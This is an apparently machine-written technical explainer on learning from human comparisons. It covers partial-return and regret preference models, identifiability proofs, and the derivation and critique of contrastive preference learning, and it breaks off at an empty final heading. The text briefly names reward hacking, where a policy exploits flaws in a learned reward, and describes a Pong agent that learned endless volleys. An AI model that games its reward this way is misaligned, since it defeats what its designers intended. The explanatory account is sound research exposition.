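# Regret-Based and Inverse Preference Learning: Training from Human Comparisons without a Reward Model

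## How machines learn from comparisons, and why some methods drop the reward model

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine from human judgments of the form "this behaviour is better than that one". It is useful when people can recognise good behaviour but would struggle to define a numerical score for it, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip or a chatbot giving a helpful answer. Engineers usually use the judgments to fit a reward model, a function that scores each action in each situation, and then train the machine to maximise its total score. In work on language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

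Since 2023, several methods have dropped the reward model. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) fits the machine's behaviour directly to human judgments. Inverse preference learning (IPL) fits an estimate of long-run reward to them, and a reward function can be derived from that estimate by algebra. Both methods use terms from ordinary reinforcement learning.

### A robot vacuum on its way to the dock

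Take a robot vacuum in a long corridor of numbered squares, with its charging dock at one end. The state is the square the vacuum is on, and its two actions are to move one square towards the dock or one square away. Each move brings a reward of −1 and the task ends at the dock, so the shortest trip has the highest total reward. The states, actions, rewards and the rule for how actions change the state make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the vacuum got there.

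A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t moves ahead by γ^t. The direct trip from five squares away has a return of −5 without discounting (γ = 1) and about −4.1 with γ = 0.9. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter. It is 10 moves at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

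The value V of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action there first and following the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V^{\pi}(s')\right]$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the expectation averages over the states the action might lead to. The advantage, A = Q − V, is the Q-value of the action minus the value of the state. When Q and V are those of the best possible policy, A is the optimal advantage, A*.

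Five squares from the dock, without discounting, the optimal value is −5. A move towards the dock gives a reward of −1 and leaves four squares to go, so its Q-value is also −5 and its optimal advantage is zero. A move away gives the same reward but leaves six squares to go, so its Q-value is −7 and its optimal advantage is −2, which accounts for the wasted move and the move needed to undo it. In general, the optimal advantage is zero for a best action and negative for any other action.

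### From comparisons to a policy in two stages

Suppose now that nobody has written the reward down. A judge watches two segments, short stretches of states and actions, and picks the better one. To get from such choices to a reward, the designers need a preference model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers one segment to another. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took theirs from Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952:

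$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2))}}, \qquad R(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

The symbol ≻ means "preferred to", and r̂ is the estimated reward. R is the partial return, the sum of rewards within the segment, so this version of the formula is called the partial return model. If two segments have equal partial returns, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A segment whose partial return is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose partial return is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings used to predict who wins.

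Fitting the reward is then ordinary supervised learning. The designers adjust r̂ to minimise the cross-entropy loss over all recorded comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\right]$$

The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the judge chose the first segment, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for a tie. A comparison adds 0.13 to the loss if the model gave the chosen segment an 88% chance of being preferred, but 2.13 if it gave that segment 12%, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit.

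Comparisons cannot fully determine the reward, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the difference in total reward between two segments of equal length unchanged. In statistical terms, the data identify only differences in reward (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the learned rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread.

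Their system ran as a loop. The policy acted in a simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to collect more of the predicted reward. Meanwhile, the system picked pairs of one- to two-second clips from the resulting behaviour and sent them to a person to compare. The reward model trained on a growing database of these answers while the policy kept learning. The team also averaged several reward models and assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even on easy comparisons.

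With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks, though training was less stable. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were more mixed. The method learned the backflip, which had no ready-made reward, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, and the results were poor. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless volleys. The reward model had been trained only on early behaviour, and its scores were unreliable in the new situations the policy later reached.

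The two-stage method became widespread anyway. Liu and colleagues describe it as the standard framework for aligning language models, where imitation learning comes first and a penalty keeps the final policy close to the one learned by imitation. They contrast it with one-stage methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons of whole responses without a separate reward model. Most methods for control tasks also still use two stages, according to *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

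### Fixed datasets, bootstrapping and entropy

Much of the later work is offline, meaning the learner gets a fixed dataset and cannot try anything out. In the setting Yang and colleagues describe, one or more behaviour policies produced the recorded behaviour, and people compared some pairs of segments from it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, attributes the difficulty of offline learning to counterfactual queries. The learner has to estimate what would have happened if the vacuum had turned left, when the data only include it turning right.

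Bootstrapping makes this worse. Most algorithms learn a Q-value from one observed reward plus their own current estimate of the next state's value, instead of waiting for the whole return. Suppose the corridor has a staircase, the data contain no case of the vacuum driving down it, and the network gives doing so a high Q-value. An algorithm that looks for the best next action will copy that error into the Q-values for the square before the stairs, then for the square before that. If the vacuum could experiment, it would fall once and lower its estimate, but offline training provides no such correction. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, identified this as a key source of instability in the methods of the time.

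CPL also needs a variant called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for staying random as well as for doing well:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_t + \alpha H_t\right]$$

The learner looks for the policy with the highest J. Here r_t is the reward at step t, and H_t is the entropy of the policy's choice at that step, the average of −log π over the available actions, which grows as the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The temperature α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. The best policy under this objective spreads its probability across actions so that the odds between two actions grow exponentially with the gap in their Q-values, divided by α. For a gap of 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 at α = 1 and about 22,000 to 1 at α = 0.1. A method that learns the best policy's probabilities has therefore also learned its advantages,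 and vice versa. V and Q now include the entropy bonus, so the rule that a best action has an advantage of exactly zero holds only in the ordinary setting without that bonus.

### The case against the pipeline

The simplest objection to methods with a reward model is that they train many networks. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, count up to four: the reward model, one or two critics (networks that estimate values) and the policy. The standard offline baseline, P-IQL, fits a reward function to comparisons and then runs an algorithm called implicit Q-learning, which also has to learn a Q-function, a value function and a policy. Each of the four has settings to tune.

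An error in the reward also affects the other parts. It enters the critic's targets, bootstrapping spreads it, and the policy then learns to favour actions that the critic overvalues. Hejna and Sadigh attribute the large differences between training runs to this process. Yang and colleagues offer some evidence on the effect of reward errors. On two simulated walking tasks, they held the rest of a pretrained system fixed and specified the goal once with the true reward and once with a reward fitted to comparisons. The fitted rewards clustered towards the middle of the range, and the resulting behaviour scored substantially lower. This measures how much an imperfect reward reduces performance, but it doesn't show whether a method with no reward model would have got more out of the same comparisons, because scarce labels hurt every method.

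The reward model is also useful because, once fitted, it can score any amount of behaviour that no person has looked at. Christiano and colleagues credit it with cutting the human feedback needed by roughly a factor of a thousand. Liu and colleagues list reward hacking (a policy exploiting flaws in the learned reward) and heavy computation among the pipeline's faults, but still think an explicit reward model can be better when data are scarce or the preference model is somewhat wrong.

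Another objection is that the partial return model can mispredict people's judgements. If the vacuum is again five squares from the dock, a judge might compare a clip of it moving two squares closer with a clip of it moving two squares further away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts that the judge is equally likely to choose either, but almost anyone would prefer the first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses examples like this to argue against the model. In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and the other shows a car that has just escaped the wall with a scrape. The speeding car has the higher partial return because its clip ends before the crash.

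They propose instead that people respond to regret, the total amount by which a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones. The vacuum's regret is 0 in the first clip and 4 in the second, so the same logistic formula now gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. (In online learning theory, "regret" instead means the reward an algorithm forgoes over a whole run of learning.) The proposal is demanding because the judge must be able to tell good decisions from bad ones. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that a judge may not know the optimal policy. They assume instead that judges add up the reward within the clip and then estimate how the policy they are watching would continue.

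### Two questions that often get run together

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) makes a single argument that fitting a reward both rests on a mistaken view of human judgment and leads to hard optimisation problems. Both claims may be true, but neither implies the other. What human judges respond to is a different question from whether the learning algorithm needs a separate reward model, and existing work covers every combination of answers.

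| Work | What judges respond to | Separate reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Partial return | Yes |
| Knox and colleagues | Regret | Yes |
| Hejna and Sadigh (IPL) | Partial return | No |
| Hejna and colleagues (CPL) | Regret | No |
| Assmus and colleagues (SP3O) | Reward in the segment plus expected future reward under the policy on view | No |

Knox and colleagues changed only the quantity inside the logistic formula; they kept the cross-entropy loss and still fitted a reward function. IPL keeps the partial return model and computes the reward from Q-values by inverting the Bellman equation. This removes one network, but IPL still bootstraps, meaning it estimates values from other estimated values. CPL starts from the regret model and replaces each optimal advantage with the log-probability of the action under the policy, so it only has to learn the policy.

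CPL differs from reward-model methods based on partial return in both its preference model and its lack of a reward network, so if it performs better, the cause could be a more accurate model of how people judge, simpler training, or both. Comparing IPL with P-IQL comes closer to isolating the effect of the reward network, because both assume partial return. Knox and colleagues isolate the effect of the preference model by comparing two reward learners that differ only in the quantity used in the logistic formula.

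## Theory: what the regret model says and what it can identify

Regret compares what a segment achieved with what was possible from the state where it began. In a world without chance, where every action leads to one known next state, the regret of a segment σ with n actions is

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big)$$

V*(s₀) is the best return available from the first state. The bracket is the reward collected along the way plus the best return still available from the last state. The subscript d stands for "deterministic".

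The formula, from Knox and colleagues, gives the regrets of 0 and 4 stated earlier for the vacuum's two clips. Both clips start five squares from the dock, where V* is −5. When the vacuum moves two squares closer, it collects −2 and ends where V* is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. When it moves two squares away, it also collects −2 but ends where V* is −7, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4.

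Subtracting one regret from the other shows where the two models part ways:

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}_d(\sigma_1) = \Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\Big) + \big(\Delta V(\sigma_1) - \Delta V(\sigma_2)\big)$$

The first bracket is the difference in partial return, the only term the partial return model uses. ΔV is the value of a segment's last state minus the value of its first, and it is +2 for the approaching vacuum and −2 for the retreating one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the ΔV terms cancel and the models coincide when two segments start in the same state and both run to the end of the task. Judgments of complete trips from the same square therefore can't show which model is right, and telling the models apart requires clips that stop partway or start in different places.

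### Good decisions with bad luck

The deterministic formula gives wrong results when outcomes are random. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe and get 0, or take a risk that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 the other half, after which the task ends. With a prize of 11, the risk is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the best action and V* at the start is 0.5.

| What happened | Deterministic regret | Regret as V* − Q* |
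|---|---|---|
| Took the risk, won 11 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Took the risk, lost 10 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Played safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By the deterministic formula, an agent that made the right choice and lost has far more regret than one that made the wrong choice. Knox and colleagues remove the luck by adding a correction at each step, equal to how much better things turned out than the action's Q-value predicted: r + V*(s′) − Q*(s, a). The reward and the next state's value then cancel, which leaves

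$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

With discounting, each term is multiplied by γ^t. In a deterministic environment, the correction is zero and the two formulas agree. In any environment, the new formula is zero for a segment whose actions are all optimal and positive for every other segment.

Choosing a formula also means assuming something about how people judge. Someone who calls the losing gamble bad is judging the outcome, while someone who calls it a sound bet is judging the decision. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win is the reverse case, a poor decision with a good outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design could push them in one direction. In a follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox,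 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) note that the partial return model always describes outcome-based judgments, whereas the regret model can describe outcome-based judgments with the deterministic formula and decision-based ones with the general formula. Only the general formula has the theoretical guarantee described next.

### What unlimited judgments would reveal

Suppose judges follow some preference model exactly and label every possible pair of segments of length n infinitely often. The model is identifiable if, for every n and every true reward function, any reward function and discount factor that fit those labels as well as possible have the same set of optimal policies as the true ones. The learned reward function can therefore differ from the true one.

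Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. A reward function that perfectly fits unlimited labels must reproduce the true preference probability for every pair of segments, so it must rank all segments by regret in the same order as the true reward does. The lowest possible regret is zero, and only segments made up entirely of optimal actions reach it. The segments with the lowest regret are therefore the same under both rewards. Every optimal action in every state appears in at least one of these segments, because an agent can always follow it with more optimal actions. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal actions in every state, and so the same optimal policies.

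The proof uses only which segment a judge picks more than half the time, so it doesn't need the logistic formula and works whether or not judges make mistakes. It does need zero to mean the same thing everywhere. Partial return has no value with a fixed meaning, since −2 may be the best that two moves can achieve from one square and a poor result from another.

### Three failures of partial return

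The gamble is the simplest counterexample. If the prize drops from 11 to 9, the risk is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should play safe. A judge who follows partial return without error ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing with either prize, so the labels stay the same even though the right action has changed. A judge who follows regret ranks both risky clips equally and above the safe one when the prize is 11, but ranks the safe clip above both when the prize is 9.

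If the judge errs exactly as the logistic formula predicts, they will pick the safe clip over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. The learner could therefore, in principle, infer the prize from how often the judge makes this mistake. Knox and colleagues object to depending on this because the noise is supposed to represent human error, and there is no reason to expect human error to follow the formula so precisely.

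Another test of the problem used 5×5 grids, with 3,000 computed labels per grid. A safe exit gave a reward of 50, and risky exits gave one of two rewards with equal probability. Each learner trained on labels from its own preference model. The regret learner reached near-optimal behaviour in every grid. The partial return learner did so when the two risky rewards were 1 and −50 or 100 and −1, but never when they were 1,000 and −50. When they were 100 and −1,000, it failed in all ten grids with noiseless labels and succeeded in all ten with noisy labels.

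The failure doesn't depend on chance, as Knox and colleagues show with a deterministic version. An agent can finish in one move with a reward of −10 or take a detour of two moves. If each detour move has a reward of −4, the detour is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, the total is −12 and the single move is better. In both cases, an error-free judge comparing one-move clips by partial return prefers either detour move to the single move, so the labels are again the same even though the better route changes.

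The next failure occurs at any noise level. Suppose we add 2 to every reward in the corridor, so that each move gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. The vacuum should now roam forever, because docking would stop it from collecting more reward. But the constant cancels out between clips of equal length, so every preference probability stays the same. The problem arises in tasks whose length depends on what the agent does, which includes most tasks with a goal. If every run has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to each and does no harm. Regret labels do change whenever the constant changes which actions are best.

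Knox and colleagues limited this problem by fixing the reward after the end of a task at zero and including clips that finish early, so that a three-move clip might contain one real move and two empty ones. Comparing such clips with ones that contain more real moves shows whether an extra move helps or hurts. Without the early-finishing clips, the partial return learner did much worse on both computed and human labels, while the regret learner did about as well as before. This fix assumes that judges put no value on the time after a task ends, which may be wrong if they are pleased that the machine is free to do something else.

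Finally, under partial return, one-move segments carry no information about the discount factor. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 3 now and a reward of 5 four moves later. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth about 3.3 and the agent should wait, but with γ = 0.8, it is worth about 2.0 and the agent should take the 3. A one-move segment contains a single undiscounted reward, so the labels are the same for both values of γ. Under regret, even a one-move comparison depends on whether waiting was right, because V* and Q* include the discounting.

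This is the least serious of the failures, because designers usually choose γ themselves. Knox and colleagues reply that the judge's γ can't be observed, and that psychologists have long found that people don't discount by a constant factor per step. The second point also counts against the regret model, because its theorem assumes a single γ too.

### Comparing lotteries

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that preferences based on partial return can determine the reward completely, except on transitions that can never happen. This result assumes a known discount factor, logistic noise and comparisons between segments of any length, including empty ones. For instance, comparing one move of the vacuum with an empty clip settles the added constant, because the judge picks the move 27% of the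 time if its reward is −1 and 73% of the time if its reward is +1. The counterexamples above therefore depend on restrictions on the data, such as error-free labels or segments of equal length. Those restrictions are common, though, and it is strange to ask a person whether they prefer a clip to nothing at all.

Skalse and colleagues also consider judges who compare lotteries, meaning probability distributions over whole trajectories. A judge who cares about average return would choose a coin flip between 11 and −10 over a certain 0, but would refuse the flip if the prize were 9 instead of 11. The two prizes therefore lead to different choices even if the judge never makes mistakes. Varying the odds reveals the size of the prize, because the judge is indifferent at a 47.6% chance of winning if the prize is 11 and at 52.6% if it is 9.

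Comparisons of this kind determine the reward up to changes that don't affect the optimal policies. Such changes include multiplying all rewards by a positive number, altering them on transitions the agent can never reach, and potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back on leaving. Regret uses the same sort of information, because Q* averages over all the outcomes an action might lead to, but the judge has to do this averaging mentally after seeing only one possible outcome.

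Averaging also discards information. A gamble between 11 and −10 and a gamble between 1 and 0 are both worth 0.5 at even odds, so both produce the same regret labels. This doesn't matter for the original task, but if the chance of winning drops to 10%, the first gamble is worth −7.9 and the second 0.1. An agent with a safe option worth 0 should then refuse the first gamble and accept the second.

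Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Nothing computed from optimal Q-values can determine how an action's reward is spread over its possible outcomes, and the learned reward may be almost unconstrained in an environment with different transition probabilities. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state, as they do in the gamble. Regret labels are the better guide to acting in the environment where people gave them, but a designer who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere may learn more from judgments of outcomes.

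### The judge in the proof

The theorem's result is still the standard view. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), for example, credits the regret model with better identifiability than partial return. But no real dataset comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Knox and colleagues counted nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments on a single 10×10 grid, but they collected 1,812 human judgments.

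Their simulations suggest that the regret model keeps some of its advantage with less data. On 100 randomly generated deterministic grids, where each learner again trained on labels from its own model, the regret learner was near-optimal in 83 grids after 30 comparisons and the partial return learner in 73. After 3,000 comparisons, the counts were 96 and 91. The gap is modest, and the simulations don't show how either learner would do with labels from people who follow neither formula.

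The more doubtful assumption is that judges can recognise optimal behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the dependence on an unknown optimal policy as the regret model's main drawback. Assmus and colleagues propose an alternative that requires less of judges, who look ahead using the policy they are watching. But it doesn't subtract the value of the starting state, so a clip that begins beside the dock gets credit for its position, even if the vacuum did nothing skilful to get there.

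Even a judge who knows the optimal policy might give more useful labels by not assuming the agent will follow it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a judge who follows regret prefers it. If the trained car then drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge. The paper replaces the optimal advantage with the advantage under whatever policy the judge believes the agent will follow, and defines the ideal belief as the one whose labels produce the best trained policy.

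With unlimited error-free labels and a learner able to represent any policy, the judge's ideal belief is that the agent will act optimally. With few labels or a limited learner, assuming optimality can produce a worse policy than a more pessimistic belief would. Unlimited labels are therefore part of what makes optimal behaviour the right standard for the judge, as well as a condition of the proof.

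A wider problem affects every proof that assumes a known formula for the judge. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, writes the log-odds of a choice as

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the true difference in reward, β is how much attention the judge gives to this particular comparison, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. If judges split evenly, the options may be equally good, or the difference may be large but hard to notice. Xing proves that choice probabilities alone can't separate reward, attention and defaults, however many labels there are. In one example with three items, every majority favours the better item, and the standard model still ranks the second-best item above the best, because attention varies between pairs.

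Xing's analysis concerns reward differences, but regret differences can be substituted for them. The proof by Knox and colleagues is then more robust than the learning method built on it. Uneven attention doesn't change the majority choice as long as β is above zero and there is no default, and the majority choice is enough to rank segments by regret. A learner that fits one logistic formula to all the data can still go wrong, as in the three-item example. Defaults are worse because a strong enough one, such as a liking for smooth-looking motion, would reverse some majority choices and make the ranking itself wrong.

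### Why the first regret algorithm stayed small

Even with ideal judges, the learner has to compute regret to test a candidate reward function against the labels. This requires V* and Q* for that reward, and finding them means solving the whole task. The candidate changes with every training step, so an exact method would have to solve the task thousands of times.

Knox and colleagues avoided this with successor features. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = φ · w, where φ lists the features of a transition and w holds the unknown weights. For a given policy π, the successor features ψ are the expected discounted totals of each feature from a state and action onward:

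$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi_t\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w$$

Suppose the vacuum's features are "made a move" and "reached the dock". From five squares away, without discounting, the policy of driving straight to the dock has feature totals of 5 moves and 1 docking. If a move is worth −1 and docking 0, the policy's value is −5. If a move is worth −2 and docking 50, its value is 40. Once the totals are known, the policy's value under a new candidate reward can be found by multiplying each total by its new weight and adding the results, with no planning.

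The algorithm prepares these totals for a library of policies. For each candidate reward, it estimates Q* and V* by taking a maximum over the values of the policies in the library, smoothed so that gradients can pass through it. It then puts the estimated regret into the logistic formula and adjusts w to reduce the cross-entropy loss. To build the library for the grid on which people gave their judgments, Knox and colleagues drew random reward functions and found the best policy for each, stopping when 300 draws in a row had produced no new policy. They removed any policy that was also optimal for the true reward, because including it would have given the algorithm the solution. This left 70 reward functions over six features.

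The method worked on that grid, but suitable features and a good policy library are hard to supply elsewhere. Someone has to choose the features, and a weighted sum of them has to describe what people want reasonably well. One could give every possible transition its own feature, but then the learner couldn't generalise from one situation to another. The library must contain reasonably good policies for unseen rewards. If it doesn't, the estimates of V* and Q* are too low, possibly by different amounts. The estimated regret of a good action can then fall below zero, but the proof relies on zero being the minimum.

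Training was also slower than with partial return. The loss repeatedly dropped and then spiked, so Knox and colleagues kept the weights from the best point in the run. Hejna and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, call the regret algorithms that preceded CPL brittle because they estimate gradients while the reward function keeps changing. They also note that nobody had tested these algorithms beyond simple grid worlds.

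Knox and colleagues were nonetheless optimistic about scaling. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, also began with algorithms that solved a full task at every learning step, and researchers later found ways to avoid this.

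## Theory: deriving contrastive preference learning

The regret learner of Knox and colleagues had to re-estimate the best possible values whenever its candidate reward changed. CPL avoids this because it has no candidate reward.

### From advantages to log-probabilities

The exponential odds of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning give the best policy's probability for each action:

$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_{a'} e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}$$

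where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q* − α log π* = α log Z for every action. The left-hand side is the Q-value plus the entropy bonus, and its average over the policy's actions is the value of the state. So V* = α log Z, and subtracting this from Q* leaves

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$$

Hejna and colleagues take this identity from Brian Ziebart's 2010 work on maximum causal entropy. Suppose α = 1 and moving towards the dock has a Q-value 2 higher than moving away. The best policy then moves towards the dock with probability 0.88 and away with probability 0.12. The logarithms of these probabilities, −0.13 and −2.13, are the two advantages, and they differ by 2, just as the Q-values do.

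The regret model puts the discounted sum of optimal advantages into the logistic formula. Replacing each advantage with α log π* gives

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{S(\sigma_1)}}{e^{S(\sigma_1)} + e^{S(\sigma_2)}}, \qquad S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi^*(a_t|s_t)$$

This formula contains no reward, value or Q-value. To train a policy network π_θ, CPL uses the network's probabilities in place of those of π* and minimises the cross-entropy loss over the recorded comparisons:

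$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\sum \log \frac{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S_\theta(\sigma^+)} + e^{S_\theta(\sigma^-)}}$$

Here σ⁺ is the segment the judge chose and σ⁻ the one they rejected. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no simulator, no bootstrapping and no other network. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) starts from the same regret model and from CPL.

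When α and γ are both 1, e^S is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions in a segment, called the segment probability here. In this example, the corridor's staircase is beside square five, so the vacuum has a third action there, which appears in none of the clips. The current policy moves towards the dock with probability 0.5 on square five and 0.4 on square four, so the approach clip has a segment probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The policy moves away with probability 0.3 on square five and 0.2 on square six, so the retreat clip has a segment probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the judge prefers the approach clip, the loss is −log(0.2/(0.2 + 0.06)) ≈ 0.26, and training lowers it by making the approach more likely relative to the retreat.

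The temperature α determines how strongly a judge's choices affect the policy. Suppose judges choose one action over another 88% of the time in one-step clips from the same state. At α = 1, the policy that fits these choices favors the preferred action by 7.4 to 1. At α = 0.1, the setting Hejna and colleagues used for simulated robot arms, the odds are about 485 million to 1. They also set the discount factor γ to 1, and they list having to know the judge's discount factor as a limitation of the method.

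### Why not fit the advantage directly?

One could instead train a network to output the advantage of each action, put its outputs into the regret formula and derive a policy from them afterwards. The trouble is that most functions aren't the optimal advantage of anything. Since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, a valid advantage function must satisfy

$$\sum_a e^{A(s,a)/\alpha} = 1 \quad \text{in every state}$$

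Outputs of 0 and −2 for the vacuum's two moves have the right gap, but at α = 1 their exponentials sum to 1.14 instead of 1. Outputs of 3 and 1 have the same gap and an even larger sum. Comparing two moves from the same square can't reveal this error, because only the gap matters there, but the error does affect comparisons between different squares, since inflated outputs make every move from a square look good. The network could therefore fit a judge's choices by giving high scores to places instead of actions. If most of the preferred clips happen to be near the dock, it might score every move there highly, including the bad ones.

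With a handful of actions, rescaling the outputs to meet the constraint would be easy, but it would turn the network into a policy. A robot arm has a continuous range of actions, so the sum becomes an integral over all possible movements in every state. Hejna and colleagues call this constraint intractable to enforce for large networks. A policy network satisfies it automatically because its output is a probability distribution. A Gaussian policy, for example, outputs a mean action and a spread around it, and its density always integrates to 1. The same property removes the arbitrary constant that can be added to a reward model's outputs.

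It also leads to Proposition 1, which is that the advantage function CPL learns is always optimal for some reward. To see why, take any policy π̂ and let the reward be α log π̂. Another policy π then gets this reward plus an entropy bonus of −α log π at each step, which on average comes to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\alpha \log \hat\pi - \alpha \log \pi\right] = -\alpha\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi)$$

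The KL divergence on the right measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise, so no policy does better than π̂.

The proposition is weaker than it may sound, because it applies to any policy that gives every action some probability, even an untrained one. For example, at α = 1, a vacuum that drives away from the dock 90% of the time is optimal for a reward of −0.11 for driving away and −2.30 for approaching. Hejna and colleagues also conclude that more preference data can only improve the estimate of the judge's reward, but a batch of unlucky labels can make the estimate worse.

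### What unlimited comparisons guarantee

According to Theorem 1, CPL recovers the optimal policy for the judge's actual reward if judges follow the regret model with logistic noise, the number of comparisons is unlimited and the network can represent any policy.

The loss is lowest when the learned policy π̂ predicts every choice probability exactly, so the difference in score between any two segments must match the true difference. Consider two segments that are identical except for their last action. The shared steps cancel, which means π̂ and π* must have the same ratio between the probabilities of those two actions. This is true of every pair of actions in that state, and the probabilities of both policies add up to 1, so the policies are the same. (The published proof sums over the last action instead, a step that works as written only if α and γ are both 1. The version here works for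 any positive values.)

In their 2022 proofs, Knox and colleagues used the ordinary advantage, which is zero for every best action, whereas CPL uses the advantage with the entropy bonus. If four actions are equally good and the rest are terrible, the best policy chooses each of the four about 25% of the time, so each has an advantage of about −1.39 at α = 1. If only one action is good, its advantage is close to zero.

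If one flawless two-step clip comes from an open room with four equally good directions and another comes from a narrow passage with only one, the ordinary regret model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. CPL's version gives the passage clip a 94% chance at α = 1 and 57% at α = 0.1. People have no obvious reason to judge clips this way, although the effect disappears as α approaches zero.

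The 2022 proof also doesn't apply with the entropy bonus, because it requires every flawless segment to have zero regret. Hejna and colleagues cite that proof in support of their theorem, but the argument from pairs of actions doesn't depend on it. That argument instead fixes the scale in each state by using the requirement that probabilities add up to 1.

They also interpret identifiability as meaning that the loss can reach zero. The KL divergence between the real and predicted choice probabilities, which they use in their proof, can reach zero. But the cross-entropy loss that the algorithm minimises stays above zero as long as judges are inconsistent. For example, if judges choose one segment 73% of the time, the average loss on that pair can't fall below 0.58.

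Hejna and colleagues also claim that the loss is convex, which would rule out false minima where training could get stuck. The loss is convex in the log-probabilities. They describe the requirement that the probabilities sum to one as convex too, but it is not. If one policy splits two actions 90–10 and another splits them 10–90, averaging their log-probabilities gives each action a probability of 30%, for a total of only 60%. Even if the requirement were convex, gradient descent might not find the policy in the theorem, because training changes the weights of a network and the log-probabilities are not a simple function of those weights.

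The network may not be able to represent that policy either. In the robot-arm experiments, every policy was a Gaussian with a fixed spread. If an arm can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, the optimal policy has two peaks, but a Gaussian has only one, which may fall between them. Finally, later work disputes the theorem's assumption that judges measure every clip against the optimal policy, no matter which policy produced the clip.

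### Many policies with the same loss

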